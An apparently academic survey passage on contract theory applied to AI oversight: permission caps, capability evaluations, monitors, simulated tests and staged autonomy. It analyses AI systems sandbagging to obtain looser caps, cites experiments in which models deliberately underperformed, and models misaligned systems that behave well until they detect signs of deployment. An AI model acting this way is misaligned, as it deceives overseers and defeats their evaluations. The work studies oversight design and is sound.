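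Once h exceeds 4, a developer that knew the types would order 4 units from the trustworthy system and fewer from the untrustworthy one. No menu can do this if each system can pass as the other, because the system with the lower net cost, here the untrustworthy one, must get at least as much work. Laffont and Martimort call this conflict non-responsiveness. The developer has to offer both systems the same contract, regardless of what they might reveal about themselves.

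Most of the trustworthy system's loss of access is then a precaution against harm. At h = 8, its access falls from 6 units to 2. A developer that didn't mind paying rent would still cut access to 3 units, because a system that might be untrustworthy would get the same access. The developer cuts the last unit, from 3 to 2, to save rent.

Even that unit depends on several assumptions. Evaluations must fail to tell the two systems apart. The untrustworthy system must value each additional unit of access more than the trustworthy one does. If it only wanted to be deployed, giving the trustworthy system less access wouldn't make imitation less attractive. The rent must also make the developer worse off. This is doubtful when neither system needs paying and the developer can't charge for access, since the untrustworthy system's private benefit then doesn't make the developer worse off, apart from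 the harm. The developer would still reduce the trustworthy system's access, but no part of the reduction would be meant to save rent.

### What a weak system cannot fake

A chess program can play below its strength but not above it. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied agents like this, whose true type limits what they can claim to be. Bergemann and colleagues apply the idea to AI systems, which can conceal a capability in an evaluation but can't fake one.

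This removes the second of the four conditions on the principal's menu in the running example. That condition required the less capable agent to do at least as well with its own contract as with the capable agent's, and it is no longer needed because the less capable agent can't take the capable agent's contract. The first condition remains, because the capable agent can still pass as the less capable one.

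Nothing changes in the basic example, because the second condition didn't constrain the principal. Krähmer and Strausz (2024), in *Unidirectional Incentive Compatibility*, prove that with a continuous range of types, one-sided imitation doesn't change the optimal contract when neither the principal's value for the work nor the outside option depends on the agent's type.

The outside-option results change considerably when imitation is one-sided. Krähmer and Strausz show that the excess work disappears, because it served only to deter agents with higher costs. With an outside option of 22, the capable agent now does 8 units instead of 10, and the principal's expected payoff rises from 12 to 14. With an outside option of 28, the principal now does better to keep the capable agent than to shut it out, which removes the one case in which a better alternative led to exclusion.

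It does, however, let a principal give the capable agent less work than the less capable one. Suppose again that the agents differ in ability, with costs of 2 and 4 per unit, and that each unit of the capable agent's work also does 6 units of harm. A principal that knew the types would order 2 units from the capable agent and 6 from the other. A principal that didn't know them would have to order 3 from each if each agent could imitate the other. If only the capable agent can imitate, the best menu pays the capable agent 12 for 2 units and the other agent 16 for 4 units. The less capable agent would make a profit of 4 on the capable agent's contract, but it can't show the ability needed to claim it.

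The principal orders 2 units from the capable agent, which is what it would order if it knew the types. The restriction therefore isn't a screening distortion, though this case looks much more like a developer restricting its strongest system. Screening still cuts the less capable agent's order from 6 units to 4, and the capable agent still earns a rent of 8. The principal loses 6 whenever it deals with the capable agent, but if it turned that agent away, the agent would pose as the less capable type and the principal would lose 8.

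In all these cases, the capable agent earns a rent because it can hide its capability. If agents could exaggerate their ability but not conceal it, the principal could offer 8 units for 16 and 6 units for 24, as in the known-type benchmark. The capable agent couldn't take the second contract, and the less capable agent would lose 16 on the first. Neither would earn a rent, and the principal would have no reason to distort either order. A test that reliably caught sandbagging would have the same effect.

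Real evaluations fit the one-sided pattern only roughly. A weak system can score well on questions whose answers it saw in training, so some capabilities can be faked. Bergemann and colleagues also assume that if a strong system can pass as a middling one, and a middling one as a weak one, then the strong system can pass as the weak one. Without this assumption, a principal might do better with a scheme that has some agents misreport their type. For example, the principal could give middling systems a good contract for claiming to be weak, if strong systems couldn't make the same claim convincingly. Green and Laffont found a condition under which truthful reports are enough, but Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, later argued that this condition may be too restrictive.

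Trustworthiness is harder to verify than ability. According to Bergemann and colleagues, a developer has to worry about systems that pretend to be more aligned than they are, as well as systems that pretend to be less capable. Imitation between trustworthy and untrustworthy systems would be one-sided only if a trustworthy system would never pose as an untrustworthy one. In that case, with h at 8, the developer could pay an untrustworthy system 8 to identify itself and do no work, and could raise the trustworthy system's access from 2 units to 4, increasing the developer's expected payoff from 2 to 4. But a trustworthy system could collect the same 8 by claiming to be untrustworthy, which takes no special ability, so the developer would be relying entirely on its honesty.

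## What does a cap on permissions do when the principal cannot pay the agent?

In the running example, the principal gets the two agents to reveal their types by offering different payments for different amounts of work. A developer that decides which tools an AI system may use, or how much it may spend, often has no payment to offer and can only choose what to permit. Delegation means letting the agent choose from a permitted set of actions, without payments that depend on the choice. The simplest way to define that set is with a permission cap, an upper limit on the actions the agent may take.

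Without payments, the principal has nothing to offer an agent in exchange for a tighter limit, so an agent that wants to do more will choose whichever option permits more. The lack of payments changes both why a principal restricts an agent and which agents it can restrict.

### How a spending limit works

The economist Bengt Holmström set out the theory of delegation in 1977. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) describes a typical case, in which a firm's division managers may approve investments up to a certain size and their superiors decide on anything larger. The managers know more about the projects, but they tend to want bigger ones than the owner does.

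Suppose the right size for an investment, θ, measured in millions, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only the manager observes θ, and the manager prefers to invest θ + 0.2, where 0.2 is the manager's bias. The owner's loss is the square of the distance between the actual investment and θ.

If the manager can invest any amount, every investment is 0.2 too large and the average loss is 0.04. If the owner ignores the manager and always invests 0.5, the average loss is about 0.083. The owner does best with a spending limit of 0.8, which reduces the average loss to about 0.029. The manager then invests θ + 0.2 when θ is below 0.6 and 0.8 when θ is higher.

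With the cap, the owner loses some of the benefit of the manager's knowledge, since a project that deserves 1 gets the same 0.8 as one that deserves 0.65. In return, the cap curbs the manager's excess on the projects in between. The two effects balance at 0.8 because the cap only matters when θ is above 0.6. The average θ in those cases is 0.8, which is what the owner would invest if it knew only that θ was above 0.6. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives a general form of this condition and shows that a more biased agent should have a tighter cap. Here the right cap for a bias of b is 1 − b, until b reaches 0.5 and the manager has no discretion left.

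The owner does not set this limit to keep the manager's payoff down. Under their assumptions, Ball and Gao rewrite the owner's average payoff as a weighted sum of the manager's payoffs at different values of θ, and only the highest value has a negative weight. At every other value, the owner has no reason to object to a higher payoff for the manager. In the running example, by contrast, the principal pays every unit of rent that the agent keeps.

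### When a simple cap is not the best permitted set

Holmström considered intervals, meaning permitted sets without gaps, and later economists asked when a principal could do better with a more complicated set. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) gave conditions under which an interval is best, and showed that they hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. They applied the theory to a monopolist with private information and to the rules of legislatures. An interval may not be best if the agent's bias changes a lot with circumstances. Ball and Gao recount one such case, in which the best permitted set contains only two actions.

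A cap may also discourage the agent from gathering information, because an agent with little control over the decision has little reason to make the effort. Ball and Gao study an agent that starts out ignorant of θ and can learn it with effort. When the bias is small, the best permitted set has both a cap and a gap around the action the agent would take if it stayed ignorant. The manager above would invest 0.7 if ignorant, so the gap would forbid investments close to 0.7 and make ignorance less attractive. For some levels of effort, the owner even prefers a slightly biased manager to an unbiased one, because an ignorant, unbiased manager would choose 0.5, which is the owner's own best guess, and forbidding it would hurt the owner more.

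An AI system that has to investigate before it acts could respond to a cap in the same way if investigating meant giving up something it valued. The model of AI systems that follows excludes this possibility, because the system in it always learns the circumstances.

### A cap that depends on an evaluation

Bergemann and colleagues put an AI system in the manager's place and make its ability uncertain as well. A system of capability c can take any action up to c, so a system with c = 0.6 falls short whenever the circumstances call for more than 0.6. The developer knows how the system's bias, b(c), depends on its capability. The bias is never negative and is at most the smaller of 0.5 and c.

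The developer doesn't know the system's ability, c. It announces which cap will follow each evaluation result, evaluates the system, and deploys it under the cap for the result it got. The system then observes θ and takes the action min{θ + b(c), c, ā}, where ā is the cap. This is the system's preferred action, θ + b(c), unless its ability or the cap is lower.

For any cap above the bias that the system is able to reach, the developer's average payoff is

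−āb² − (1 − ā)³/3 + 2b³/3.

As the cap ā rises, this payoff changes at the rate (1 − ā)² − b², which is zero when ā = 1 − b. A developer that knew the system's type would therefore set the cap at min{c, 1 − b(c)}. If c is below 1 − b(c), the system may do everything it can. Raising the cap above 1 − b(c) would give the system more room to respond to circumstances, but that room is worth less than the added damage from the bias.

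The evaluation only partly reveals a system's capability, c, because a system can score below its capability but not above it. Suppose a score of 0.8 led to a cap of 0.78 and a score of 1 led to a cap of 0.70. A biased system with a capability of 1 would aim for a score of 0.8 to get the higher cap. Bergemann and colleagues show that systems will reveal their capability only if the cap never falls as the reported capability rises.

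Payments would relax this requirement, as in the earlier example where the principal paid the capable agent extra to accept less work than the less capable one. A developer that can't pay a capable system has no such way to get it to agree to a tighter cap.

Bergemann and colleagues treat the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as public commitments of this kind, since the policies set stricter requirements for models that score higher on capability tests. If those requirements amount to tighter caps, a biased system that understands the policy has a reason to sandbag. They cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or to the removal of knowledge. The models were given this information directly, so the results don't show how often a system would work it out for itself.

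### Whether bias grows with capability

The best schedule of caps depends on how bias changes with capability. The numbers here are calculated from Bergemann and colleagues' formulas, using bias profiles they plot and assuming that c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

If bias falls with capability, for example as b = 0.5 − 0.4c, the developer can do as well as if it knew every system's type. The cap it would set for a known type rises from 0.5 for the weakest system to 0.9 for the strongest, so no system gains by underperforming. Weaker systems would prefer the looser caps but can't pass the tests for them. The strongest system still loses the top tenth of its range, as it would if its type were public.

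If bias rises with capability, the known-type cap eventually falls, and the developer can't use it. The best it can do is to apply one cap to every system, which restricts only those able to exceed it. Testing capability is then worthless for setting permissions. When the common cap a* restricts anyone, it satisfies

1 − a* = √(average of b(c)² among systems with c above a*).

Bias could also rise and then fall with capability, so that middling systems are the least trustworthy. For this case, Bergemann and colleagues fit a least-squares curve to the squared bias, requiring that the curve never rise with capability. The curve must also account for the fact that no system can exceed its own ability. The cap is 1 minus the square root of the fitted value. In their illustration, bias climbs from 0.08 at c = 0.5 to 0.48 at c = 0.75 and drops back to 0.08 at c = 1. The cap rises with capability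 up to about 0.57, stays there for systems with c up to about 0.84, and then rises to 0.92 for the strongest, because a system that proves it is highly capable also proves that it isn't very biased.

Bergemann and colleagues present all three patterns as possibilities. A developer using the result would need to know which one holds, but a system that can hide its capability may also be able to hide its bias.

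### How much of the restriction comes from hidden information?

The case where bias rises with ability is the most relevant to developers who restrict their strongest systems. In this example, bias is 0.4c − 0.1 and c is again spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so bias grows from 0.10 for the weakest system to 0.30 for the strongest. Bergemann and colleagues' formula gives a common cap of about 0.749. The table compares this cap with what a developer would do if it knew each system's type. A system that can't reach the cap is limited by its own ability.

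| Capability | Bias | Highest action allowed, type known | Highest action allowed, type hidden | Range lost if type known | Effect of hiding the type on the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.140 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.180 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.79 | 0.216 | 0.784 | 0.749 | 0.006 | −0.035 |
| 0.85 | 0.240 | 0.760 | 0.749 | 0.090 | −0.011 |
| 0.88 | 0.252 | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.132 | +0.001 |
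| 0.95 | 0.280 | 0.720 | 0.749 | 0.230 | +0.029 |
| 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.749 | 0.300 | +0.049 |

The developer restricts its strongest systems most. A system with a capability of 1 loses a quarter of its range, while one with a capability of 0.7 loses nothing. If the developer knew the types, it would restrict the strongest system further, to 0.70, so its lack of information is not the reason for the restriction.

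Private information tightens the limit only for systems with capabilities between about 0.75 and 0.88. These are the systems that a stronger one would imitate, so they bear the distortion, as the less capable agent does in the running example. Systems below about 0.79 would face no restriction if the developer knew their type. Above 0.88, private information loosens the limit.

The common cap removes an average of 0.063 from the top of a system's range. About 92 percent of this restriction would remain if the developer knew every system's type, because it limits the damage from bias. The other 8 percent comes from private information. Knowing the types would nevertheless raise the average restriction slightly, to 0.064, because the developer would be stricter with the strongest systems.

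When the developer cannot pay the system, the strongest system gains extra freedom to act instead of money. Its average loss, measured as the squared distance from the action it prefers, is 0.056 under the common cap, compared with 0.072 if the developer knew its type. The developer's average loss from that system rises by much less than the system gains, from 0.0540 to 0.0547. The system's gain is comparable to an information rent, but the developer objects to it only because the system uses the extra freedom in a biased way.

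Averaged over all systems, the developer's loss is 0.0396 with no caps, 0.0371 with the best common cap and 0.0370 when the developer knows each system's type. Even then, most of the loss remains, because systems are also biased below the cap and weak ones can't respond fully to high values of θ.

These proportions depend on the range of bias chosen. If bias instead ran from zero to 0.5, the highest the model allows, the common cap would be about 0.66, and roughly 85 percent of the restriction would remain even if the developer knew each system's type. The strongest system would gain more from hiding its type, because a developer that knew its type would permit only actions up to 0.50, which amounts to no discretion.

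Bergemann and colleagues also consider systems that are all fully capable but differ in bias, where each can claim to have any bias. If no system is too biased, a single cap again does at least as well as any menu of permitted sets, and it equals 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. Suppose half the systems have a bias of 0.1 and half have a bias of 0.3. The common cap is about 0.78. If the developer knew each system's bias, the caps would be 0.90 and 0.70. The less biased system loses 0.22 of its range under the common cap, and more than half of that loss occurs because the developer cannot identify it.

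### An AI that may be hostile

Private information has the largest effect when the AI could be either a friend or an enemy. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a designer who asks an AI which patients to treat. The AI wants either what the designer wants or the exact opposite, and the designer controls what it may learn about each patient. The designer gains 1 from treating someone who needs treatment, loses 1 from treating someone who doesn't, and gets zero from leaving a patient untreated.

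In their opening example, 40 percent of patients need treatment. The designer lets the AI use a characteristic that splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent. At best, the smaller group consists of exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this honestly, and the designer's average payoff is 0.4. At worst, the groups are the same, but a hostile AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do. This matches the known total of 40 percent, so the designer can't detect the lie and treats the entire larger group. None of them need treatment, and the designer's payoff is −0.6. If the designer had told the AI nothing, it would have treated nobody and got zero.

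The designer can limit the damage by limiting how much of the population the AI can influence. If only 25 percent of patients need treatment, and the AI may use only a characteristic that singles out 1 percent of them, a hostile AI can cause the mistreatment of at most that 1 percent, and a friendly AI can help only the same group. Fudenberg and Liang show that when fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment, the most good and the most harm the AI can do each grow at a constant rate as its influence increases.

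This makes partial access less attractive than it is in the sandbagging model. With squared losses, a cap helps most where the system's errors are largest, so an intermediate cap is best. In Fudenberg and Liang's case, every extra 1 percent of patients adds the same gain and the same risk. A designer that takes a weighted average of the two cases will therefore give the AI either full information or none, unless the two balance exactly.

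When needs are more evenly divided, the designer may choose a "hedge point" between full trust and distrust. If half the patients need treatment, even a characteristic that singles out 1 percent lets the AI induce treatment of the other 99 percent. As the designer gives more weight to the worst case, it withdraws the AI from one group at a time. It starts with the groups where treatment is nearly always or nearly never needed, because it could gain the most from the AI's advice where its own information is closest to a coin toss.

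Fudenberg and Liang also let the designer limit how informative the characteristics can be. When at most a third of patients need treatment, a designer who is moderately concerned about the worst case chooses characteristics that identify some patients who certainly need treatment and group everyone else together. The AI's evidence can then prove that a patient needs treatment, but never that a patient doesn't.

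A designer that knew the AI's type would give a friendly AI full information and a hostile one none. Any restriction on a friendly AI is therefore due to private information. In the sandbagging example, most of the restriction would remain even if the designer knew each system's type, because every system has some bias and even the best-understood of the strong systems would need a cap.

When a hostile AI passes as friendly, it gains exactly what the designer loses, so limiting the AI's gain is the same as limiting the damage. This brings the model closer to the running example, where the principal loses one unit for each unit of rent. But the designer can't offer a menu that would lead hostile and friendly AIs to reveal their types, so it has to restrict both.

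### When the AI hides options from the principal

An AI may also conceal what is possible. *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) studies an agent that knows which options exist and can hide some of them but can't invent any. A more capable agent knows every option that a less capable one knows, and others too. The principal chooses from the options the agent discloses, whereas Bergemann and colleagues' developer permits a set of actions and lets the system choose. Once the agent discloses an option, the principal can see exactly how it would affect them both.

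The agent hurts the principal by hiding options, even when the principal knows how capable the agent is. In that case, Gan and Li's solution is for the principal to threaten the agent with the worst available outcome if it withholds anything. The principal can then choose its favourite option, provided this leaves the agent no worse off than the punishment would.

If the principal doesn't know the agent's capability, it can't tell when the agent is withholding some of it. The payoff it promises the agent must therefore never fall as the agent discloses more, or the agent would disclose less. Gan and Li prove that the best arrangement divides the range of possible capabilities, or types, into intervals. Within each interval, either every type gets the outcome it would get if the principal knew its type, or every type gets the same payoff.

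In one of the paper's examples, a seller runs a test to persuade a buyer to approve a product. Suppose 30 percent of products are sound, and the buyer approves any product that is at least 50 percent likely to be sound. A seller with a perfect test wins approval 30 percent of the time. A test that is right only 70 percent of the time gives a positive result for 42 percent of products. Half of those are sound, which is just enough for the buyer to approve them all. The seller with the perfect test would therefore rather pretend to have the worse one.

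In Gan and Li's model, the buyer sets a quota, a fixed share of products that it will approve if the evidence is good enough. The quota lies between 30 and 42 percent, so the seller with the perfect test gets more approvals than it would if the buyer knew its capability, and the seller with the barely adequate test may get fewer. A common cap has a similar effect on AI systems whose bias rises with capability. To get the seller to use the better test, the buyer also has to approve some products that it knows are unsound when the perfect test finds too few sound ones to fill the quota.

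Gan and Li state that their agent earns no information rent. In their model, an agent that poses as a less capable one gets exactly what the less capable one would get. In the running example, by contrast, a capable agent that takes the less capable agent's contract profits from its lower cost. But Gan and Li's seller with the perfect test still gains from being able to hide it, so private information can be valuable to the agent even when there is no rent in their sense.

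This result assumes less knowledge than the textbook result. Flattening the promised payoff in this way helps the principal whatever the agent's type, so the general form of the arrangement doesn't depend on how likely each type is, although the size of the quota still does.

### What a real cap would have to satisfy

Bergemann and colleagues mark their September 2026 paper as preliminary and describe its applications as deliberately stylised. Their caps aren't always the best possible permitted sets, though they came close in simulations. The model also puts every action on one scale, so a cap stops exactly the actions a biased system would overdo. Real permissions are harder to rank, since a system with no spending authority could still do serious harm with a single command. The model's squared loss also gives little guidance about rare disasters.

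The sandbagging model covers one evaluation followed by one deployment, and the developer must keep to the caps it announced. That commitment matters most when bias rises with capability. Under the common cap of 0.749, a system with a capability of 1 loses nothing by scoring honestly. But the developer would then know the system's type and prefer to lower its cap to 0.70, so a system that expected this would sandbag.

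In firms, too, the owner can overrule a manager after hearing what the manager knows. Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, analyse this by varying the principal's power to commit. They find that when the bias is small, a spending limit is best for any smooth distribution of circumstances. But the principal may also do best to give the agent no discretion, and the best choice depends on its power to commit.

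## Do limited affordances, monitoring and withheld autonomy work as screening distortions?

Most of the permission cap in the last example would have stayed in place even if the developer had known each system's type, because it limited the damage from bias. The same could be true of the other ways in which developers restrict AI systems. Four questions help to tell whether a measure does the same job as the cut from 6 units to 4 in the running example:

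- Does it reduce the value that the system produces?
- Does it make it less rewarding for one type of system to pass as another?
- Would the developer drop it if it knew the system's type?
- Does the developer fix it in advance, as a known response to what the system reports or how it scores in an evaluation?

The answer to all four questions is yes for the cut from 6 units to 4. The principal gives up 2 of the surplus from the less capable agent and lowers what the capable agent would gain by imitating that agent from 12 to 8. The principal would return to 6 units if it could see the agent's cost, and it announces the menu before the agent chooses. A measure may still be worth taking if one of the answers is no, but it then either reduces rents without giving up work or serves some other purpose.

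### Limited affordances

Tian distinguishes a system's capability, what it can do, from its authorisation, what the developer permits it to do. The system can take an action only if it is both capable and authorised. Removing a tool therefore limits the actions the system can take without changing its capability.

A developer can sometimes withhold a tool without losing any useful work. Suppose a system scores poorly in an evaluation, and the developer is deciding whether to give it a tool that only a more capable system could use. The tool makes no difference if the score reflects the system's true ability, but a system that has been underperforming could use it. In the running example, let the tool be worth a private benefit of 3 to the capable agent and nothing to the less capable one. If the contract for 4 units included the tool, the capable agent would gain 11 instead of 8 by taking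 that contract, and the principal would have to pay it 3 more to reveal its type. Leaving the tool out saves the 3 and isn't a distortion, because the amount of work stays the same. A developer therefore has every reason to do this before giving up useful work to reduce the rent further.

Most tools are useful to weaker systems too, so removing them reduces output. This loss may serve both to prevent accidents and to reduce the stronger system's rent. Suppose that without accident risk, a principal that knew the agents' types would order 8 units of work from the capable agent and 6 from the less capable one. Now suppose that each unit of work needs a unit of access, and that each unit of access given to either agent exposes the principal to an expected accident loss of 1. A principal that knew the types would then order 7 and 5 units, while one that didn't would order 7 and 3. In the second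 case, the less capable agent loses 3 units, one as a precaution against accidents and two to reduce the other agent's rent. The capable agent loses one unit, purely as a precaution. Similarly, a developer that takes tools away from its strongest system because it fears accidents isn't doing so to limit rent.

A restriction can influence what a system reveals only if the system expects particular results to lead to particular limits, or if training has shaped it to behave as if it did. If a developer removes a tool after an incident that nobody foresaw, the removal can't have influenced what the system revealed beforehand.

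But linking access to results can distort the results. In a simple model by Tian, a system can score anything up to its true capability, and a higher score makes the developer less likely to deploy it. The system's penalty for underperforming is half the square of the shortfall. Suppose the system values deployment at 1, and each point of score lowers the chance of deployment by 0.4. The system then scores 0.4 below its capability, because the added penalty for scoring any lower would outweigh the gain from a higher chance of deployment. If the developer used the score only half the time, the shortfall would be 0.2. The evaluation measures performance perfectly in both cases, so the underperformance comes entirely from how the developer uses the result.

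In this model every system underperforms by 0.4, unless its score reaches zero. A developer could therefore recover the true capability by adding 0.4 to any positive score. But the developer would have to know how much the system values deployment, which is unlikely when the system's preferences are in doubt.

Tian also considers the reverse incentive, in which two agents compete for one future deployment and the better performer is more likely to get it. If deployment is worth 2 to each agent, and each point of lead adds 0.2 to an agent's chance of getting it, both perform at a level of 0.4 without being paid. The developer withholds deployment from one agent to motivate both. This is unrelated to screening, because the agents have no private types to reveal.

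### Monitoring

Monitoring changes what the principal can find out without necessarily changing how much work the principal orders. Suppose a check sometimes exposes a capable agent that has taken the less capable agent's contract. Let P be the expected penalty for such an agent, which is the chance of exposure multiplied by the size of the penalty. The capable agent's gain from imitation falls from 2q₂ to 2q₂ − P, and the principal's best menu changes as follows.

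| Expected penalty for understating ability (P) | Units ordered from the less capable agent | Rent of the capable agent | Principal's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 22 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 24 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 24.75 |
| 12 or more | 6 | 0 | 25 |

Until P reaches 8, monitoring saves the principal money but doesn't increase the amount of work it orders. The penalty reduces the rent by the same amount whatever the size of the order, so a fifth unit would still add 2 to the rent, and the principal still stops at 4. When P is between 8 and 12, the principal can order P/2 units before imitation becomes profitable. Once P is above 12, the distortion is gone. A developer that introduces moderate monitoring and keeps its restrictions in place may therefore be acting consistently.

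The principal can restore the order at a lower chance of exposure if the penalty grows with the size of the contract. Suppose the largest possible penalty is taking back the entire payment of 4 per unit after the agent has done the work. With a 25 percent chance of exposure, an imitator expects to lose 1 per unit, half of what it gains from each unit, and the principal raises the order to 5. At 50 percent, imitation brings no gain at any quantity, and the order returns to 6.

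These results assume that checks are free and never accuse an honest agent, and that the principal can enforce the penalty. False alarms weaken the check. Suppose P is 8, but the honest less capable agent expects to lose 2 through mistaken penalties. It will refuse the work unless the principal pays it 2 more. An imitator would also collect that 2, so the capable agent's rent rises from zero to 2. If the penalty hurts the agent without giving the principal anything, as with retraining or shutdown, the principal's expected payoff falls from 24 to 22. An AI system may also have little that it would mind losing, in which case the principal has no large penalty to use.

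A check of this kind makes imitation less rewarding, and it deters imitation only if the agent knows about it in advance. The principal would drop the check if it knew the agent's cost. But the check doesn't reduce the amount of useful work, apart from the effort spent on checking, so it is an alternative to the distortion. A strong enough check makes the distortion unnecessary.

Trusted monitoring of AI systems often targets harmful actions rather than hidden capability. Tian distinguishes verification, which limits the claims a system can make about itself, from monitoring, which produces evidence about things such as what the system has done. A developer looking for harmful actions would keep monitoring even if it knew exactly how capable the system was.

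### A weak monitor with its own bias

The monitor's preferences may differ slightly from the developer's. Bergemann and colleagues study a weak monitor that oversees a strong system. The right action, θ, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The strong system prefers θ + b, the monitor prefers θ + w, and a human, who prefers θ, decides how much power the monitor should have. The monitor can't observe θ, but it does observe the bias b, perhaps by reading the system's written reasoning.

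A monitor with the least power can only approve or reject. If it approves, the system acts freely. Otherwise, the action defaults to 1/2. A monitor with more power can choose which actions the system may take. A monitor with the most power can attach a reward to every action. It sets the rewards to cancel the difference between the two biases, so the system chooses θ + w, the monitor's preferred action.

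The table gives the human's average loss, measured as the squared distance from θ, when the monitor's bias is 0.1. The figures come from the formulas in the paper.

| What the monitor can do | Human's loss, unbiased system | Human's loss, system with a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.090 |
| Choose the permitted actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Choose the rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

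Giving the monitor more power helps when the system is biased and does harm when it is unbiased. For example, when the monitor can choose which actions to permit, it forbids the unbiased system from taking any action below 0.2, because the monitor prefers higher actions than the human does. It also caps the biased system at 0.9, whereas an unbiased monitor would cap it at 0.7.

The human's best choice therefore depends on how common biased systems are. With these numbers, it is best to let the monitor only approve or reject if fewer than about 9 percent of systems are biased, choose permitted actions between about 9 and 12 percent, and choose rewards above about 12 percent. The best choice also depends on the monitor's own bias. If 5 percent of systems are biased, the human should let the monitor choose rewards while its bias is below about 0.06, choose permitted actions up to about 0.08,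 and only approve or reject beyond that.

Even simple approval can leave the human worse off. In the table, the monitor approves the system with a bias of 0.3, although the default action, with a loss of 0.083, would be slightly better for the human. The monitor is biased in the same direction as the system, so the system's bias causes a smaller loss for the monitor than for the human.

Rejection reduces the value produced, since the human loses everything the system knows about θ. But the monitor decides after learning the system's bias, and a human who knew that bias would also restrict the system. The restriction is meant to limit damage, not to make imitation less rewarding. The monitor holds the remaining private information, and the human limits its powers for much the same reason that an owner limits what a manager may spend.

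Bergemann and colleagues also construct a menu that eliminates the human's loss. The monitor must choose from a set of reward schedules, one for each bias the system could have, and each schedule cancels the bias it is meant for. The schedules also permit two extreme actions, which appeal to the system only if the monitor has picked the wrong schedule. If the monitor understates the system's bias by 0.1, for example, the system takes an extreme action whenever θ is above 0.9. To avoid this, the monitor reports the bias honestly, and the system then chooses θ.

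The human needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. If that limit is 0.1, the higher extreme action must be above about 1.56, on a scale where the right action never exceeds 1. But the scheme requires a very accurate monitor. An honest monitor that misread the system's bias by 0.05 would cause an extreme action one time in twenty. For a system that could do serious damage, that risk looks worse than the small losses in the table.

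### Tests in place of restrictions

A developer may be able to screen systems without restricting or punishing any of them. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a principal that runs a system on simulated tasks and can then only decide whether to deploy it. The system doesn't remember earlier tasks and can't tell a simulated task from the real one.

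An aligned system always behaves well. A misaligned system gets R if it behaves badly in deployment, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets zero if the principal doesn't deploy it. The principal gains G from good behaviour in deployment and loses 1 from bad behaviour. Every task looks the same to the misaligned system, so it must choose a single probability, p, of behaving well that applies to both the tests and the real task.

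Suppose the principal deploys only systems that behave well in all N tests. A misaligned system then expects a payoff of

p^N × [(1 − p)R − p],

which is highest when p = [N/(N + 1)] × [R/(R + 1)]. If R is 1 and there is one test, p is 1/4, so the system passes a quarter of the time. With five tests, p rises to about 0.42, but the system has to behave well five times in a row, which happens only 1.3 percent of the time. With ten tests, it passes about once in 2,700 attempts.

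If the misaligned system has more to gain from deployment, the principal may prefer to deploy it. When R is 9, the system will accept behaving well up to 90 percent of the time in return for the chance to misbehave the rest of the time. If G is 1, a system that behaves well 90 percent of the time is worth 0.8 to the principal. The principal can then run many tests and deploy any system that behaves well in close to 90 percent of them or more. Suppose a fifth of all systems are misaligned. The principal then gets 0.6 on average from deploying every system untested, 0.8 from deploying only the aligned ones, and nearly 0.96 from this looser rule.

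The gain from 0.8 to 0.96 depends on the principal keeping to its rule. Chen and colleagues show that a principal free to change its mind can get at most 0.8 in this example. If the principal strictly preferred to deploy systems it knew to be misaligned, those systems would have no reason to behave well in the tests.

If a system remembers its earlier tasks, the principal can still keep it uncertain about whether it is being tested by randomly varying the number of tests. This works as well as erasing its memory, but only with a binding rule. Otherwise the principal does no better than by ignoring the tests. A misaligned system knows it is in deployment once it has passed the largest possible number of tests, and it will misbehave then. Its clean record up to that point doesn't make the principal any more confident that it is aligned.

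Real AI systems may detect signs that a task is not a test. Chen and colleagues prove that many tests will still expose almost every misaligned system, provided that no such sign appears only in deployment. If one does, a misaligned system can behave well until it detects that sign. Ruling out such signs is hard because, as Bergemann and colleagues note, a model's belief about whether it is being tested depends on how realistic the evaluation is.

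In the model, the tests take nothing away from an aligned system, which passes every time and then acts freely. They make imitation less attractive to a misaligned system, which has to behave well on a task that may be real. A principal that knew the types and wanted to deploy only aligned systems would not need the tests. The tests screen systems without a distortion, and Chen and colleagues compare them to an "ordeal", a hurdle that sorts people when nobody can charge a price.

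The comparison is less favourable if aligned systems make mistakes. Suppose an aligned system fails 1 percent of tests by accident, and R is 9. If the principal requires a perfect record over ten tests, about 13 percent of misaligned systems pass and 10 percent of aligned ones fail. Over fifty tests, only 0.2 percent of misaligned systems pass, but 40 percent of aligned ones fail. The principal then gives up useful work to keep misaligned systems out, as in the running example.

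### Withheld autonomy

Human approval could in principle serve as a screening distortion. When the principal in the running example pays in computing capacity, a capable system that passes as the less capable type has 2 units left over for each unit of work. Suppose a human reviewer approves every step under the smaller contract, and that this stops the system from using the leftover capacity and costs the principal 1 per unit of work. The principal then orders 5 units from the less capable system, leaves the capable one no rent, and raises its own expected payoff from 20 to 22.25. Review is worthwhile if it costs less than 2 per unit.

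For this arrangement, the answer to all four questions is yes. But the reviewer spends all her time on the less capable system, because the more capable one takes the larger contract and works unsupervised. A developer that requires approval for its most capable system's actions must therefore have a reason other than screening.

The most likely reason is that the developer can't see, or can't control, what the system does with its autonomy. Economists call this hidden action, and it is a problem even when the principal knows the agent's type. Tian combines it with private information in a model of staged autonomy. In each period, the developer grants the system some control, and the system privately chooses how intensively to use it. The system's type, η, is the value it places on a unit of control. The system has a preferred intensity of use, but the developer wants more intensive use when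 it has granted more control. The developer can encourage this with rewards that depend on observable results, but only up to a limit.

The amount of control that the system loses, compared with what would be efficient, is the sum of two parts:

[γ/(γ − β²)] × (1 − η₁) × ρ^(t−1) + (β/γ) × max(βq° − L, 0).

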